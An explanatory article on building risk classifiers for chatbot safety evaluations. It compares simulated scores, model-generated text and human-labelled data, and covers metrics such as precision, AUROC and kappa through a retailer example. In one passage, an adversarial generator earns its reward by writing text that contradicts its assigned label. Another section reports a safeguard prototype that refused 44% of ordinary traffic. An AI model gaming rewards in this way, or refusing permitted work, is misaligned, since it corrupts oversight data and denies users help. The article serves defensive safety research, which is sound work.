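# Training a risk classifier for chatbot safety evaluations: synthetic data versus human-labelled data

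## What the classifier does and where its labels come from

A chatbot safety evaluation estimates how often a chatbot gives harmful responses and what kinds of harm they involve. The evaluators first assemble prompts, which they write themselves or take from real users' messages. The chatbot responds to each prompt, and a person or a program gives each response a verdict, in the simplest case "safe" or "unsafe". Each verdict applies to one evaluation outcome, which is a response together with the conversation before it, because a sentence that is harmless in one conversation can be dangerous in another.

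Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) built *Do-Not-Answer*, an early safety evaluation, by having GPT-4 write questions that a responsible chatbot should decline. They reworded or dropped the questions that turned out to be harmless, which left 939. They put each question to six chatbots and collected 5,634 responses. Three annotators judged each response independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They found 193 harmful responses, including 3 from LLaMA-2 and 85 from ChatGLM2.

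A company testing its own product needs different prompts. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a guide for teams that build applications on language models, recommends prompts that reflect real user interactions and that each target a single risk. A company whose chatbot is already in use has records of real interactions. Suppose a hardware retailer has logged 1,000,000 responses from its support chatbot, of which 2,000, or 0.2%, are unsafe. The retailer does not know the unsafe rate, and wants to estimate it and find as many of the unsafe responses as it can.

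### Why train a classifier

Reading the whole log is not feasible. At a minute per response, it would take one person about 16,700 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, and 499 of every 500 responses would be safe.

The retailer could instead use a judge model, a general language model that it prompts with its safety policy and one outcome at a time. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) puts the cost of judging a benchmark of 2,013 cases at $3 with GPT-4o and $0.20 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. At those rates, judging a million responses would cost roughly $1,500 with GPT-4o or $100 with GPT-4o-mini. The cost would be higher if conversations are long, if the retailer wants a stronger judge or several judges, or if it repeats the exercise for every new version of the chatbot.

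Speed is a better reason to use a risk classifier, which is a model, usually a small one, that learns from labelled outcomes to give a new outcome a probability or level of harm. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) timed a classifier with 150 million parameters against LlamaGuard 4, a safety model from Meta with 12 billion parameters that generates its verdict as text. On the same eight-GPU machine, the small classifier processed 244.8 responses per second and LlamaGuard 4 processed 1.31. At those rates, the retailer's log would take 68 minutes with the small classifier and almost nine days with LlamaGuard 4. The median wait for a verdict was 3.6 milliseconds with the small classifier and 718 milliseconds with LlamaGuard 4, which matters if the retailer also wants to stop harmful responses before customers see them. LlamaGuard 4 is a trained safety model, not a prompted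 judge, but it is slow because it is large and generates text, and the same is true of a large judge model.

The classifier is not given the safety policy and has to infer it from the labels, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, so a change of policy requires new labels and retraining. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take a written policy as input each time they classify something, so a developer can revise it at any time. OpenAI still found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples could perform better. In some domains, it uses small classifiers to screen all content and a slower reasoning model to review what they flag.

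### One labelled row

If the classifier learns the policy only from labels, the content and source of those labels matter. A row of the retailer's training data might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conversation | A customer writes that a drain cleaner has not worked and asks whether adding bleach would help |
| Response to be judged | The chatbot recommends adding a cup of bleach and leaving it overnight |
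| Severity | 3, on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 3 (risk of serious injury) |
| Harm category | Dangerous product advice |
| Source of the text | Customer log |
| Source of the label | Human reviewer, under the retailer's written policy |

Many evaluations record less than the row above. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use. *FlexGuard* (2026) comes closer to that row, reporting counts for its benchmark by severity, category and data source.

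The labels on a single training example can come from different sources. The safety classifier *GLiGuard* (2026) was trained on safe-or-unsafe labels from an existing dataset, WildGuardTrain, and on harm categories that GPT-4.1 assigned to the unsafe cases. *GLiGuard* describes WildGuardTrain as human-annotated, but *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) lists it as not human-labelled and adds that GPT-4 generated 85% of it. Published papers can disagree about who labelled even a well-known dataset, so a team that reuses one should check for itself.

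### Who wrote the text, and who gave the label

"Synthetic versus human" can refer to who wrote a text or to who labelled it. A person may label text that a language model wrote, or a language model may label text from a real customer. A chatbot's responses are machine-written by definition, so "synthetic text" is more useful as a term for text that someone had a model produce for the dataset, as distinct from text from actual use.

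| Combination | Who wrote the text | What fixes the label | For the support chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated scores | Nobody; there are only numbers | The assumed distribution behind each number | Draw scores from one curve for unsafe responses and from another for safe ones |
| Generated text, label by design | A language model | The instruction, before the text exists | Order 1,000 responses with dangerous advice and 1,000 without |
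| Real text, machine label | Customers and the chatbot | A language model that reads the text | Run a judge model over 20,000 logged responses |
| Generated text, human-reviewed label | A language model | A person who reads the text under written rules | Have reviewers check the 2,000 ordered responses |
| Real text, human-reviewed label | Customers and the chatbot | A person who reads the text under written rules | Have reviewers label responses from the log |

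*Do-Not-Answer* belongs in the fourth row because GPT-4 wrote the questions, chatbots answered them for the study and people labelled the answers. ToxicChat belongs in the fifth. It holds 10,166 labelled samples from real conversations with the Vicuna chatbot, according to *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025), and Ghosh and colleagues list its training labels as human. A model can also label generated text after it is written.

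Real datasets often fit more than one row, as *Aegis2.0* does. Its prompts come from earlier collections. Of its 34,248 samples, 16,880 are prompts alone, and the other 17,368 pair a prompt with a response that NVIDIA generated for the dataset. Twelve annotators labelled whole dialogues, with at least three labels for each. A dialogue can count as unsafe because of what the user asked, even when the chatbot refused, so NVIDIA used a jury of three language models to label whether the response itself was harmful in the dialogues that people had marked unsafe. The model that wrote most of the responses seldom refused, so NVIDIA also generated 5,200 refusals with another model. It is fair to call the dialogues "human-labelled", but a classifier that judges responses learns partly from the jury's labels.

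### Measuring the classifier

Suppose the retailer has trained a classifier and knows the correct label for every response in the log, although knowing this is unrealistic. A confusion matrix compares the classifier's labels with the correct ones.

| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 9,980 | 11,780 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 988,020 | 988,220 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

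Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of unsafe responses that the classifier flags, here 1,800 of 2,000, or 90%. Specificity is the share of safe responses that it does not flag, here 988,020 of 998,000, or 99%. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are unsafe, here 1,800 of 11,780, or about 15%, so more than five in six flags are false alarms.

The cause is the base rate, the share of all responses that are truly unsafe. Precision depends on it directly:

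precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

A precision figure is close to meaningless without its base rate. With a base rate of 0.2%, the formula gives a precision of 15%. On a test set that is half unsafe, the same classifier would have a precision of 99% with the same sensitivity and specificity.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is an even worse measure when unsafe cases are rare. The retailer's classifier scores 99.0%, but a program that flagged nothing would score 99.8%. The same problem appears in a study by Wang and colleagues, who trained a small classifier on their human labels and compared it with GPT-4 as a judge. They tested the classifier on each chatbot's responses after training it on the other five. Overall, the classifier reached 98.1% accuracy and GPT-4 reached 98.4%. On LLaMA-2, which gave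 3 harmful responses out of 939, both scored above 99%. But the published precision and recall averages imply that GPT-4 flagged all three harmful responses and three harmless ones, while the classifier flagged one harmful response and six harmless ones.

Many papers combine precision and sensitivity into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 0.26 for the retailer's classifier. Some average the F1 for unsafe cases with the F1 for safe ones, which usually raises the score because the safe cases are easy to classify. Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* and found that names such as "accuracy", "F1" and "safety score" often refer to metrics that use different judges and aggregation methods, so F1 scores from two papers may not be comparable.

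All of these figures assume a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a response. A lower threshold catches more unsafe responses but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe response scores above a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC also does not depend on the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing classifiers but easy to overinterpret. In the retailer's log, an AUROC of 0.99 would still mean that, on average, 9,980 safe responses rank above each unsafe one.

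Jeon and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.939 for their 150-million-parameter classifier. At the threshold they chose, it missed 42% of the cases labelled harmful in an outside test set. Those labels applied to the prompts rather than the responses. Some of the misses may therefore have been safe refusals, so the 42% is a rough figure at best.

Kappa measures the labellers instead of the classifier. It is their agreement beyond what chance would give:

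kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two reviewers read the same 10,000 responses from the log and each marks 20 as unsafe, but only 10 of those are the same. They agree on 99.8% of the responses. Two people who each marked 20 at random would agree on about 99.6%, so kappa is only 0.50, which is consistent with each reviewer having flagged only half of the responses the other flagged. Other versions of kappa handle more than two labellers. Jeon and colleagues used one to measure agreement among seven automatic safety judges on about 563,000 responses, and found a kappa of 0.23.

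### What the published datasets contain

A team can download labelled data instead of making its own, but few of the many available datasets resemble a customer chat log. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 144 open datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models, all released between June 2018 and 17 December 2024. Very few contain natural conversations between users and chatbots, and 113 are in English only. People wrote 70 of the 144 by hand, and most of these writers were researchers composing prompts for their own papers. The review describes a trend towards fully synthetic data, though language models wrote only 21 of the 102 datasets released since the start of 2023 entirely, about a fifth. Many datasets also reuse older ones, including 34 of the 59 released in 2024, which draw on them wholly or partly.

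The review's synthetic count is based on who wrote the prompts and multiple-choice questions. It doesn't show who labelled the responses, so it addresses only the first of the two questions above. Of the 144 datasets, 112 exist to test chatbots, and many of those contain prompts but no labelled responses that a classifier could learn from.

Newer reviews are larger but do not show how far the trend towards synthetic data has gone. Solanke's April 2026 catalogue lists 165 of its 195 benchmarks as English-only but does not separate synthetic from human-written data. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of their 210 benchmarks test single exchanges instead of longer conversations, and they urge developers to check synthetic data against actual patterns of use. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) describes safety datasets as "usually generated by LLMs", but this is an impression rather than a count. Fully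 synthetic evaluations continue to appear. For *Beyond Binary Labels*, released in October 2026, a language model wrote the prompts and then the grading rubric for each one.

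## Training on simulated scores

Simulated scores take the least work to produce of any training data, because nobody has to write or read a response. They suit a classifier that takes a score as input instead of text. The score might measure toxicity or how likely a response is to be a refusal. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) counted 61 papers that used it to evaluate language models. The service will close on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but other tools give similar scores.

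Suppose the retailer has a toxicity score for each of its million responses and no labels. It could make a classifier in four steps:

1. Assume how the scores are distributed. The retailer picks a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0.2 for safe responses and another with mean 0.7 for unsafe ones. Both have a standard deviation of 0.1.
2. Draw 5,000 scores from each curve.
3. Label each score "safe" or "unsafe" according to the curve it came from.
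4. Fit a classifier to 8,000 of these scores and test it on the other 2,000.

Logistic regression, a standard method for turning a score into a probability, will put the cutoff almost exactly halfway between the two means, at 0.45, and the classifier will flag every score above it. Each mean is 2.5 standard deviations from the cutoff, so the classifier correctly classifies about 99.4% of both safe and unsafe scores.

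Two normal curves are a conventional choice. Statisticians call this the binormal model, and *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) describes it as by far the most common parametric model in the field. It gives AUROC by a short formula, in which Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x:

AUROC = Φ( (unsafe mean − safe mean) / √(safe variance + unsafe variance) )

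For the retailer's curves, this comes to 0.9998.

### Why the result is circular

The retailer could have written down its classifier without drawing any scores. When two normal curves have the same standard deviation and supply equal numbers of examples, the log-odds that a score is unsafe are:

log-odds = (unsafe mean − safe mean) / variance × (score − midpoint) = 50 × (score − 0.45)

Every number on the right comes from step 1. Drawing scores and fitting a model to them recovers the same numbers with a little random error.

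The test in step 4 has the same problem. The 2,000 held-out scores come from the same two curves the retailer chose, so those curves determine the result, which has to be about 99.4%, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. A million held-out scores would reduce the standard error but add no information about customers. If the retailer had assumed means of 0.4 and 0.5, the same procedure would have given 69%.

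In physics, researchers who reconstruct an object from the waves it reflects call it an "inverse crime" to generate test data with the same model they use to interpret the data. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2004) partly defends the practice. In one example, the task is to locate a mirror from a single reflected wave, and the equations have infinitely many solutions even when the same model generates and interprets the data. The exercise reveals a flaw in the method, which a second measurement at another frequency fixes.

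A test on a model's own simulated data can be worth running, mainly because the model might fail it. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), a guide to building statistical models, says that success on such data gives "no guarantee" about real data, while failure leaves no hope that the model will work on real data. The retailer's 99.4% came from such a test, so it doesn't guarantee good results on real data.

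Safety research has used a similarly circular method with real text. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers labelled training data with Perspective scores, trained models on those labels, and then evaluated the models against Perspective scores. A model would score well for reproducing Perspective's errors.

### When the real scores differ

Suppose real safe responses have a mean score of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and real unsafe responses have a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The cut at 0.45 now falls in the middle of the unsafe curve, so sensitivity is 50%, and specificity is about 91%. In the retailer's log, the classifier would catch 1,000 of the 2,000 unsafe responses and raise about 91,000 false alarms, so its precision would be about 1%.

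Moving the threshold helps little because the real score distributions overlap too much (AUROC 0.79). A threshold of 0.60 would raise specificity to 99%, but sensitivity would fall to 23% and precision would still be only 4%.

The classifier's probabilities are less accurate than its verdicts. For a response that scores 0.55, it estimates a 99.3% chance that the response is unsafe, but the true chance in the log is about 1%. Part of the gap comes from training on equal numbers of safe and unsafe scores, but if the retailer had corrected for the 0.2% base rate, the classifier would still have estimated 23%.

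These "real" curves are also invented, and they are still normal, which is a favourable assumption. *Model-free posterior inference on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2019) notes that a classifier's scores need not be normal even when all its inputs are. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from a safety model that writes out its reasoning before each verdict were at zero or one. This left so few scores in between for setting a threshold that the model kept only about 10% of its recall when the false-positive rate had to stay at 1%. The study's own model, which gives no reasoning, produced scores that were spread across the range and tracked its accuracy well. Simulating the scores of two tools built for the same job can therefore require quite different curves.

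Real safety models also make confident mistakes, but under the retailer's curves only about one unsafe response in a billion would score below 0.1. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counted errors that safety models made with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, one of the most accurate models in the comparison, made such errors at a substantially higher rate than the study's own model.

A score may also measure the wrong thing. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one so rude or unreasonable that it would probably make people leave a conversation. The chatbot's advice to add bleach to drain cleaner is polite, so it would probably get a low toxicity score. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective scores, at the best threshold, reached an F1 of only 0.33 against human judgements of incivility.

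Even a correct curve can go out of date when the scoring model is retrained. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without assigning version numbers. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the number of toxic prompts fell by 49% overall.

The retailer could discover that something was wrong before labelling anything. Under its assumed curves and a 0.2% base rate, the classifier should flag about 8,200 of the million responses, but it would actually flag about 92,000. The retailer could not tell from that count alone whether safe responses score higher than it assumed or unsafe responses are far more common. If it then read 100 of the flagged responses, it would find about one that was unsafe, which would mostly rule out the second explanation.

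### What simulation is good for

Statisticians often simulate data, and *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2019) lists several uses, including checking code, testing and comparing methods, and working out sample sizes. The paper reviews 100 articles with simulation studies from one medical statistics journal. Of the 97 studies that drew data from an assumed model, 69 took none of their parameter values from real data. That can be acceptable when the conclusion is about a method, but the retailer was wrong to draw a conclusion about its chatbot this way.

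The simplest use of simulated scores is checking code. If the retailer's script had swapped the two labels during testing, it would have reported an accuracy of 0.6% instead of 99.4%, and the error would have been obvious. On real data with unknown labels, the same bug could be mistaken for a poor classifier.

A parameter recovery test checks whether a method can find values that the researcher already knows. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* gives an example from psychology, in which a researcher simulates the choices of a virtual person with a learning rate of 0.2 and a second parameter of 3, fits the model to those choices, and checks whether the estimates are close to those values. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, advise simulating across the whole range of parameter values, since a method may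 work in one part of the range and fail in another. The retailer could run this test on any procedure it plans to use to estimate its score curves.

Simulated data is also useful for testing predicted probabilities. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) drew two classes of data from normal distributions, much as the retailer did, so that each example's true probability could be calculated and compared with each method's prediction. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated AI evaluation scores from many distributions, including some with an excess of zeros, and also drew repeated samples from real benchmark results. The study found that bootstrap confidence intervals, a popular way to express uncertainty by resampling the data, were too narrow in nearly every setting when an evaluation had fewer than 100 items.

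A simulation can help in planning a sample size by showing how much an estimate would vary between hypothetical datasets, but the result depends on the assumed scores. *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that a common rule in medicine, to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, can give imprecise results, and that the precision depends partly on how the model's scores are distributed.

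Perhaps the retailer's best use of the simulated scores is to change one assumption at a time and see which ones matter. The table keeps the cutoff at 0.45 and replaces the assumed curves with the "real" ones, first separately and then together.

| Curves replaced | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision at a 0.2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.4% | 24% |
| Unsafe only | 50% | 99.4% | 14% |
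| Safe only | 99.4% | 91% | 2% |
| Both | 50% | 91% | 1% |

An error in the safe curve cuts precision by more than nine-tenths, compared with less than half for an error in the unsafe curve. Safe responses outnumber unsafe ones by 499 to 1, so a small change in the upper tail of the safe curve produces tens of thousands of false alarms.

Researchers who can freely change a simulation's assumptions can also produce misleading results. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, invented a prediction method that they did not expect to be better than existing ones. In their preregistered simulation, it performed almost identically to the standard method it modified. They then made it look better by altering the simulated data, removing a competing method and reporting only selected results. A team that simulates scores should write down its range of assumptions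 beforehand and report all the results.

### Replacing the assumed curves with estimates

A few hundred human-reviewed labels would improve the retailer's classifier more than any amount of further simulation. But unsafe responses are hard to find. A random sample of 300 responses would contain 0.6 unsafe ones on average, and more than half of such samples would contain none. Suppose the retailer instead draws 200 safe responses at random from the log, finds 100 unsafe ones through customer complaints and incident records, and has reviewers confirm every label.

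If these responses follow the real curves, the retailer will estimate a mean of about 0.25 for safe scores and 0.45 for unsafe ones, with standard errors of about 0.01 and 0.02. It could simulate new scores from these estimates, or skip the curves and count the labelled responses that score above 0.45. These would be about 18 of the 200 safe responses and 50 of the 100 unsafe ones, which gives 95% confidence intervals of 86% to 94% for specificity and 40% to 60% for sensitivity. Even at the top of both intervals, precision at a 0.2% base rate would be about 2%, so 300 labels are enough to reject the simulation's estimate of 24%.

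The 200 labels are not enough to choose a stricter cut, because that depends on the highest-scoring 1% of safe responses, or two responses out of 200. The retailer again has to assume a shape for the distribution of safe scores. A normal curve with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.15 puts 1.0% of safe scores above 0.60. A gamma distribution, a skewed curve with no values below zero, puts 2.9% there with the same mean and standard deviation. In the full log, that would mean about 9,800 false alarms under the normal curve and 29,200 under the gamma, and 200 labels are too few to distinguish the two curves reliably.

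*Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (Welinder, Welling and Perona, 2012) describes a method that uses unlabelled scores as well as labelled ones. The method treats all the scores as a mixture of two curves, uses the few known labels to help identify which curve is which, and estimates the curves' shapes and the base rate together. With a pedestrian detector, 20 labels gave a precision-recall curve very close to the true one. With a classifier of handwritten digits, the scores did not fit the assumed shapes and the estimate was biased, but still far better than an estimate from 100 labels alone.

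Their datasets had at most about 2,000 items. The retailer has a million unlabelled scores, almost all from safe responses, so it could estimate the safe curve very well. But its problem is harder in one respect, because the normal and gamma tails differ by about 19,400 responses above 0.60, nearly ten times the number of unsafe responses in the whole log. If the retailer assumed the wrong shape, the method could easily count the tail of the safe curve as unsafe responses. Researchers have not agreed on which shape to use. They have modelled the scores of relevant and irrelevant search results since 1963, and *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2019) lists pairs of normal, exponential, Poisson and gamma curves among their proposals.

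Other assumptions remain, whatever the shape of the score distributions. The 300 labels can't be used to estimate the base rate, because the retailer decided how many safe and unsafe responses to collect. Unsafe responses that led to complaints may score differently from those nobody noticed, such as bad advice that a customer followed without realising it was bad. The scoring tool, the chatbot and its customers would have to stay roughly as they were when the reviewers labelled the responses. The classifier would also still use only the score. If polite but dangerous advice gets the same toxicity score as polite and sensible advice, more labels will allow a more precise estimate of the overlap but won't reduce it, so the retailer would do better to train on the text of the responses.

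## Generating responses whose labels are set in advance

Training a classifier on text requires labelled examples of unsafe responses, and reviewers would have to read about 500,000 random responses from the retailer's log to find 1,000. The retailer can instead ask a language model to write 1,000 unsafe responses and label each one according to the request. That label is wrong whenever the model writes something other than what the retailer asked for.

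The main published example is *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots. It describes classifiers that block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were trained on text that language models wrote, plus a pool of benign data. These classifiers stop a response while the chatbot is still writing it. The retailer wants to score a log instead, but both tasks need the same kind of labelled text.

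### From a written policy to a training set

The process starts with a written policy. Anthropic's, which it calls a constitution, lists in plain language what the classifier should block and allow. In the published example, which covers chemical weapons, the list of harmless content is much longer than the list of harmful content. The harmless list includes ordinary chemistry, such as the properties of household chemicals, and phrases that share a word with the harmful list but not its meaning, such as "increasing concentration when working". It also includes making a fake ID, because this classifier covers only chemical weapons. "Safe" in such a dataset means "outside this policy", so a team that reuses the data for another purpose could end up with harmful text labelled safe.

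The retailer's policy could give a safe counterpart for each kind of unsafe advice:

| Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|
| Recommends combining cleaning products that react with each other | Warns the customer not to combine them |
| Explains how to replace a light switch without mentioning the power supply | Tells the customer to switch off the power first |
| Says that a ladder will hold more than its rated load | Gives the rated load |

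A model told only to "write 1,000 dangerous answers" tends to repeat a few obvious ones, so the next step is to vary the situation. *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this for a classifier of conversations between young people and chatbots. GPT-4o wrote 20 scenarios for each type of risk, specifying the user's age, gender, race and maturity, the kind of chatbot, and the topic. DeepSeek R1 then expanded the scenarios into dialogues of about five turns. The retailer could combine ten policy rules with ten kinds of customer and ten situations to get 1,000 prompts. One prompt could describe a tenant with a blocked shower who has already poured in drain cleaner and asks whether bleach would help.

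Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to follow instructions but not trained to refuse harmful ones. It wrote queries across the constitution's categories, then both harmful and harmless responses to each query. If alarming prompts always came with harmful responses and ordinary prompts with harmless ones, a classifier could get every label right from the prompt alone.

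*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's AI security lab, addresses the same problem by giving harmful prompts both harmful responses and safe ones, such as refusals. It also matches harmful prompts with similarly worded benign prompts, so that a classifier can't rely on vocabulary. But it gives the benign prompts only helpful, compliant responses. The retailer should not copy that part, because its customers mostly ask innocent questions and its main risk is a dangerous answer to one of them. The tenant's question therefore needs two responses, one that recommends bleach and one that warns against it, bringing the retailer's total to 2,000.

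To vary the style and language, Sharma and colleagues translated and paraphrased the text and changed the instructions the chatbot receives before a conversation. Classifiers generally performed better when the training data included more kinds of variation. But rewording can change the meaning, and if a paraphrase loses the "not" in "do not add bleach", the original label is no longer correct. For their test prompts, Sharma and colleagues compared a model's answers to the original and reworded versions, and dropped the reworded prompt if the answers overlapped too little.

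In Anthropic's pipeline, a second, prompted language model then removes accidental refusals, which even helpful-only models sometimes produce. A refusal labelled "unsafe" would train the classifier to flag the behaviour the policy calls for. Sharma and colleagues also advise removing off-topic text and say that low-quality examples of attacks can make a classifier worse, though they did not test all their advice in controlled experiments.

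The next step is to remove duplicates, and *SingProbe Technical Report* also removes near-duplicates. Repeated examples give a few situations too much weight. They can also inflate test scores if copies appear in both the training and test data, because the classifier can score well by memorising them. The retailer should keep all translations and paraphrases of a scenario together in either the training data or the test data.

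The last step is to add benign data, which reduces false alarms. Sharma and colleagues got theirs from contractors rather than from Claude's users. The retailer could take 10,000 random responses from its log and label them all safe without reading them, which would mislabel about 20 unsafe ones. Less obviously, the classifier may learn to distinguish generated text from real text if every unsafe example is generated and nearly every safe one is real. The 1,000 generated safe responses make this somewhat less likely, but the real ones would outnumber them ten to one.

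### Anthropic's refusal rates

Anthropic's prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat website. Sharma and colleagues had designed it and set its thresholds to resist attacks, and they accepted the false alarms. For the next version, they greatly expanded the list of harmless content, reset the thresholds and varied the training data in more ways. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals.

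Those two figures come from different policies. The prototype's constitution covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the 0.38-point increase is for chemical weapons alone. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's constitution, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%, which is the fairer figure to compare with 44%. The fall is still very large, but they changed the thresholds and the data together, so it is unclear how much the better data contributed. They also chose the new thresholds partly with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, so the classifier's refusals depended partly on real text even if its training data was synthetic.

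The rate fell again with the 2026 version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that it flagged 0.05% of production traffic when run in the background. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries and as an 87% drop from the first system.

It would be natural to credit better synthetic data, but Cunningham and colleagues followed the 2025 method for generating it. The changes they describe are mostly to the architecture:

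- One classifier reads the response together with the conversation before it. The 2025 system had separate classifiers for the user's input and the chatbot's output.
- A cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one, so a false alarm at the first stage does not cause a refusal.
- Small classifiers called probes read the chatbot's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text.
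- The larger classifiers start from newer language models.

The first change required no new training techniques, because the existing input classifier also worked well when given the response. Anthropic lists better training data as future work, including examples that show exactly where allowed content ends. The 0.38% and 0.05% figures come from different policies, traffic and thresholds, so the 87% drop can't be attributed to any one change.

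For the retailer, a false-positive rate of 0.38% would mean about 3,800 false alarms in the log, and 0.05% would mean about 500. If the classifier also caught 90% of the unsafe responses, its precision would be 32% at the higher rate and 78% at the lower. The retailer is unlikely to match either rate, because hardly any of Claude's users ask about chemical weapons, whereas many of the retailer's customers ask about drains, and dangerous advice about a drain looks much like good advice. Sharma and colleagues saw the same difficulty on a smaller scale, as refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

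### Debate, human seeds and a second opinion

Anthropic's check mainly removes refusals. Other teams have built checks that test whether the intended label is correct.

*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses a debate between language models and needs only a description of the policy and a few unlabelled examples. One model lists the ways cases can vary, then writes a borderline case for a randomly chosen label and gives reasons for that label. Another model always defends the label, while two judges assess the case independently and may revise their verdicts over two rounds. If both judges accept the label, the case goes into the training set. Otherwise, the first model revises the case using the judges' objections, and the method discards it if it keeps failing.

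A model trained on the debated data reached 85% accuracy on human-curated test cases, compared with 58% for one trained on unchecked data. When a single model criticised and revised its own cases instead, training on them gave 53%, little better than chance. Mazza and Levi suggest that a model working alone tends to reinforce its first judgement. The model trained on debated data scored 99% on test cases generated in much the same way as its training data, so testing only on generated cases would have greatly overstated its accuracy on human-curated ones.

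They also trained GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, on 1,000 generated cases for each of four policies. Its accuracy on the human-curated cases rose from 52–80% to 87–96%, depending on the policy. GPT-5-mini, which had written and judged the training cases, did about as well on three policies when prompted directly, but scored 73% on the fourth, compared with 89% for the small model. These results are promising for such a cheap training set, but Mazza and Levi work at Plurai, an AI vendor, and their human-curated test sets have only 112 to 200 cases each. One model also filled the roles of advocate and both judges, so the debate might not catch its misunderstanding of a policy.

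*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes Apple's pipeline, in which experts defined risk categories and wrote seed prompts, including borderline ones. Language models then expanded the seeds by varying the concepts, placing them in realistic requests, and changing the style and tone. This produced a million user queries, half safe and half unsafe. The classifier takes only the user's query as input, so the retailer would have to add responses.

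Simply adding more generated queries did little to improve performance on real conversations. On ToxicChat, F1 was 0.49 without generated queries, 0.59 with 100,000 and 0.55 with a million. When Ilin and colleagues kept only the generated queries that resembled real examples from ToxicChat, F1 rose to 0.77 with a smaller training set. This filtering requires some real examples of each class. The retailer could use the 100 unsafe responses it found through complaints, but it should then keep them out of the test set.

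Ilin and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which a generator learns to write queries that the classifier gets wrong. When rewarded for the classifier's errors, the generator could get the reward by writing unsafe queries when instructed to write safe ones, or the reverse, so that the classifier was right and the label was wrong. On ToxicChat, the classifier's F1 fell from 0.69 before training on generated examples to 0.57 with a generator fine-tuned on hard cases, and to 0.47 after two rounds with the reward. Part of the first drop may be due to the choice of threshold, since a measure that covers all thresholds improved at that stage. After the second rewarded round, both measures were below their starting values.

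*SingProbe Technical Report* uses a simpler rule. A language model that did not generate the synthetic examples labels each one, and the pipeline removes any example whose label differs from the intended one. Using a separate model avoids one weakness of the debate in *BARRED*, but the pipeline discards an example after one failed check. The two methods could be combined by using a different model for each role in the debate.

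### How often the text misses its label

The largest published error rate is 49.8%, for the labels in a dataset of 3,201 scam conversations. Lochstampfor and Roy (2026), in *An Expanded Synthetic Conversation Dataset for Multi-Turn Smishing Detection*, had one language model play a scammer and another play an older victim. The labels record how each conversation ends, for example with the victim complying or quickly rejecting the scam. In their second dataset, they corrected 439 of 10,985 labels, which they report as 3.9%.

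They attribute the improvement to better instructions and to a wider set of characters, including two victims whose instructions fixed how the conversation should end. However, one of these victims, Carol, was always supposed to reject the scam quickly, so a classifier might learn to associate her name with rejection.

The 3.9% is probably too low. The audit used a script with fixed rules, and a later version with broader rules flagged 5,734 more possible errors. Lochstampfor and Roy left these for manual review because some would be real errors and others false alarms. However, 121 of the 439 corrections changed "verification attempt" to "quick rejection". The main experiments combine these two outcomes into one class, so those errors would not have affected the classifiers in those experiments.

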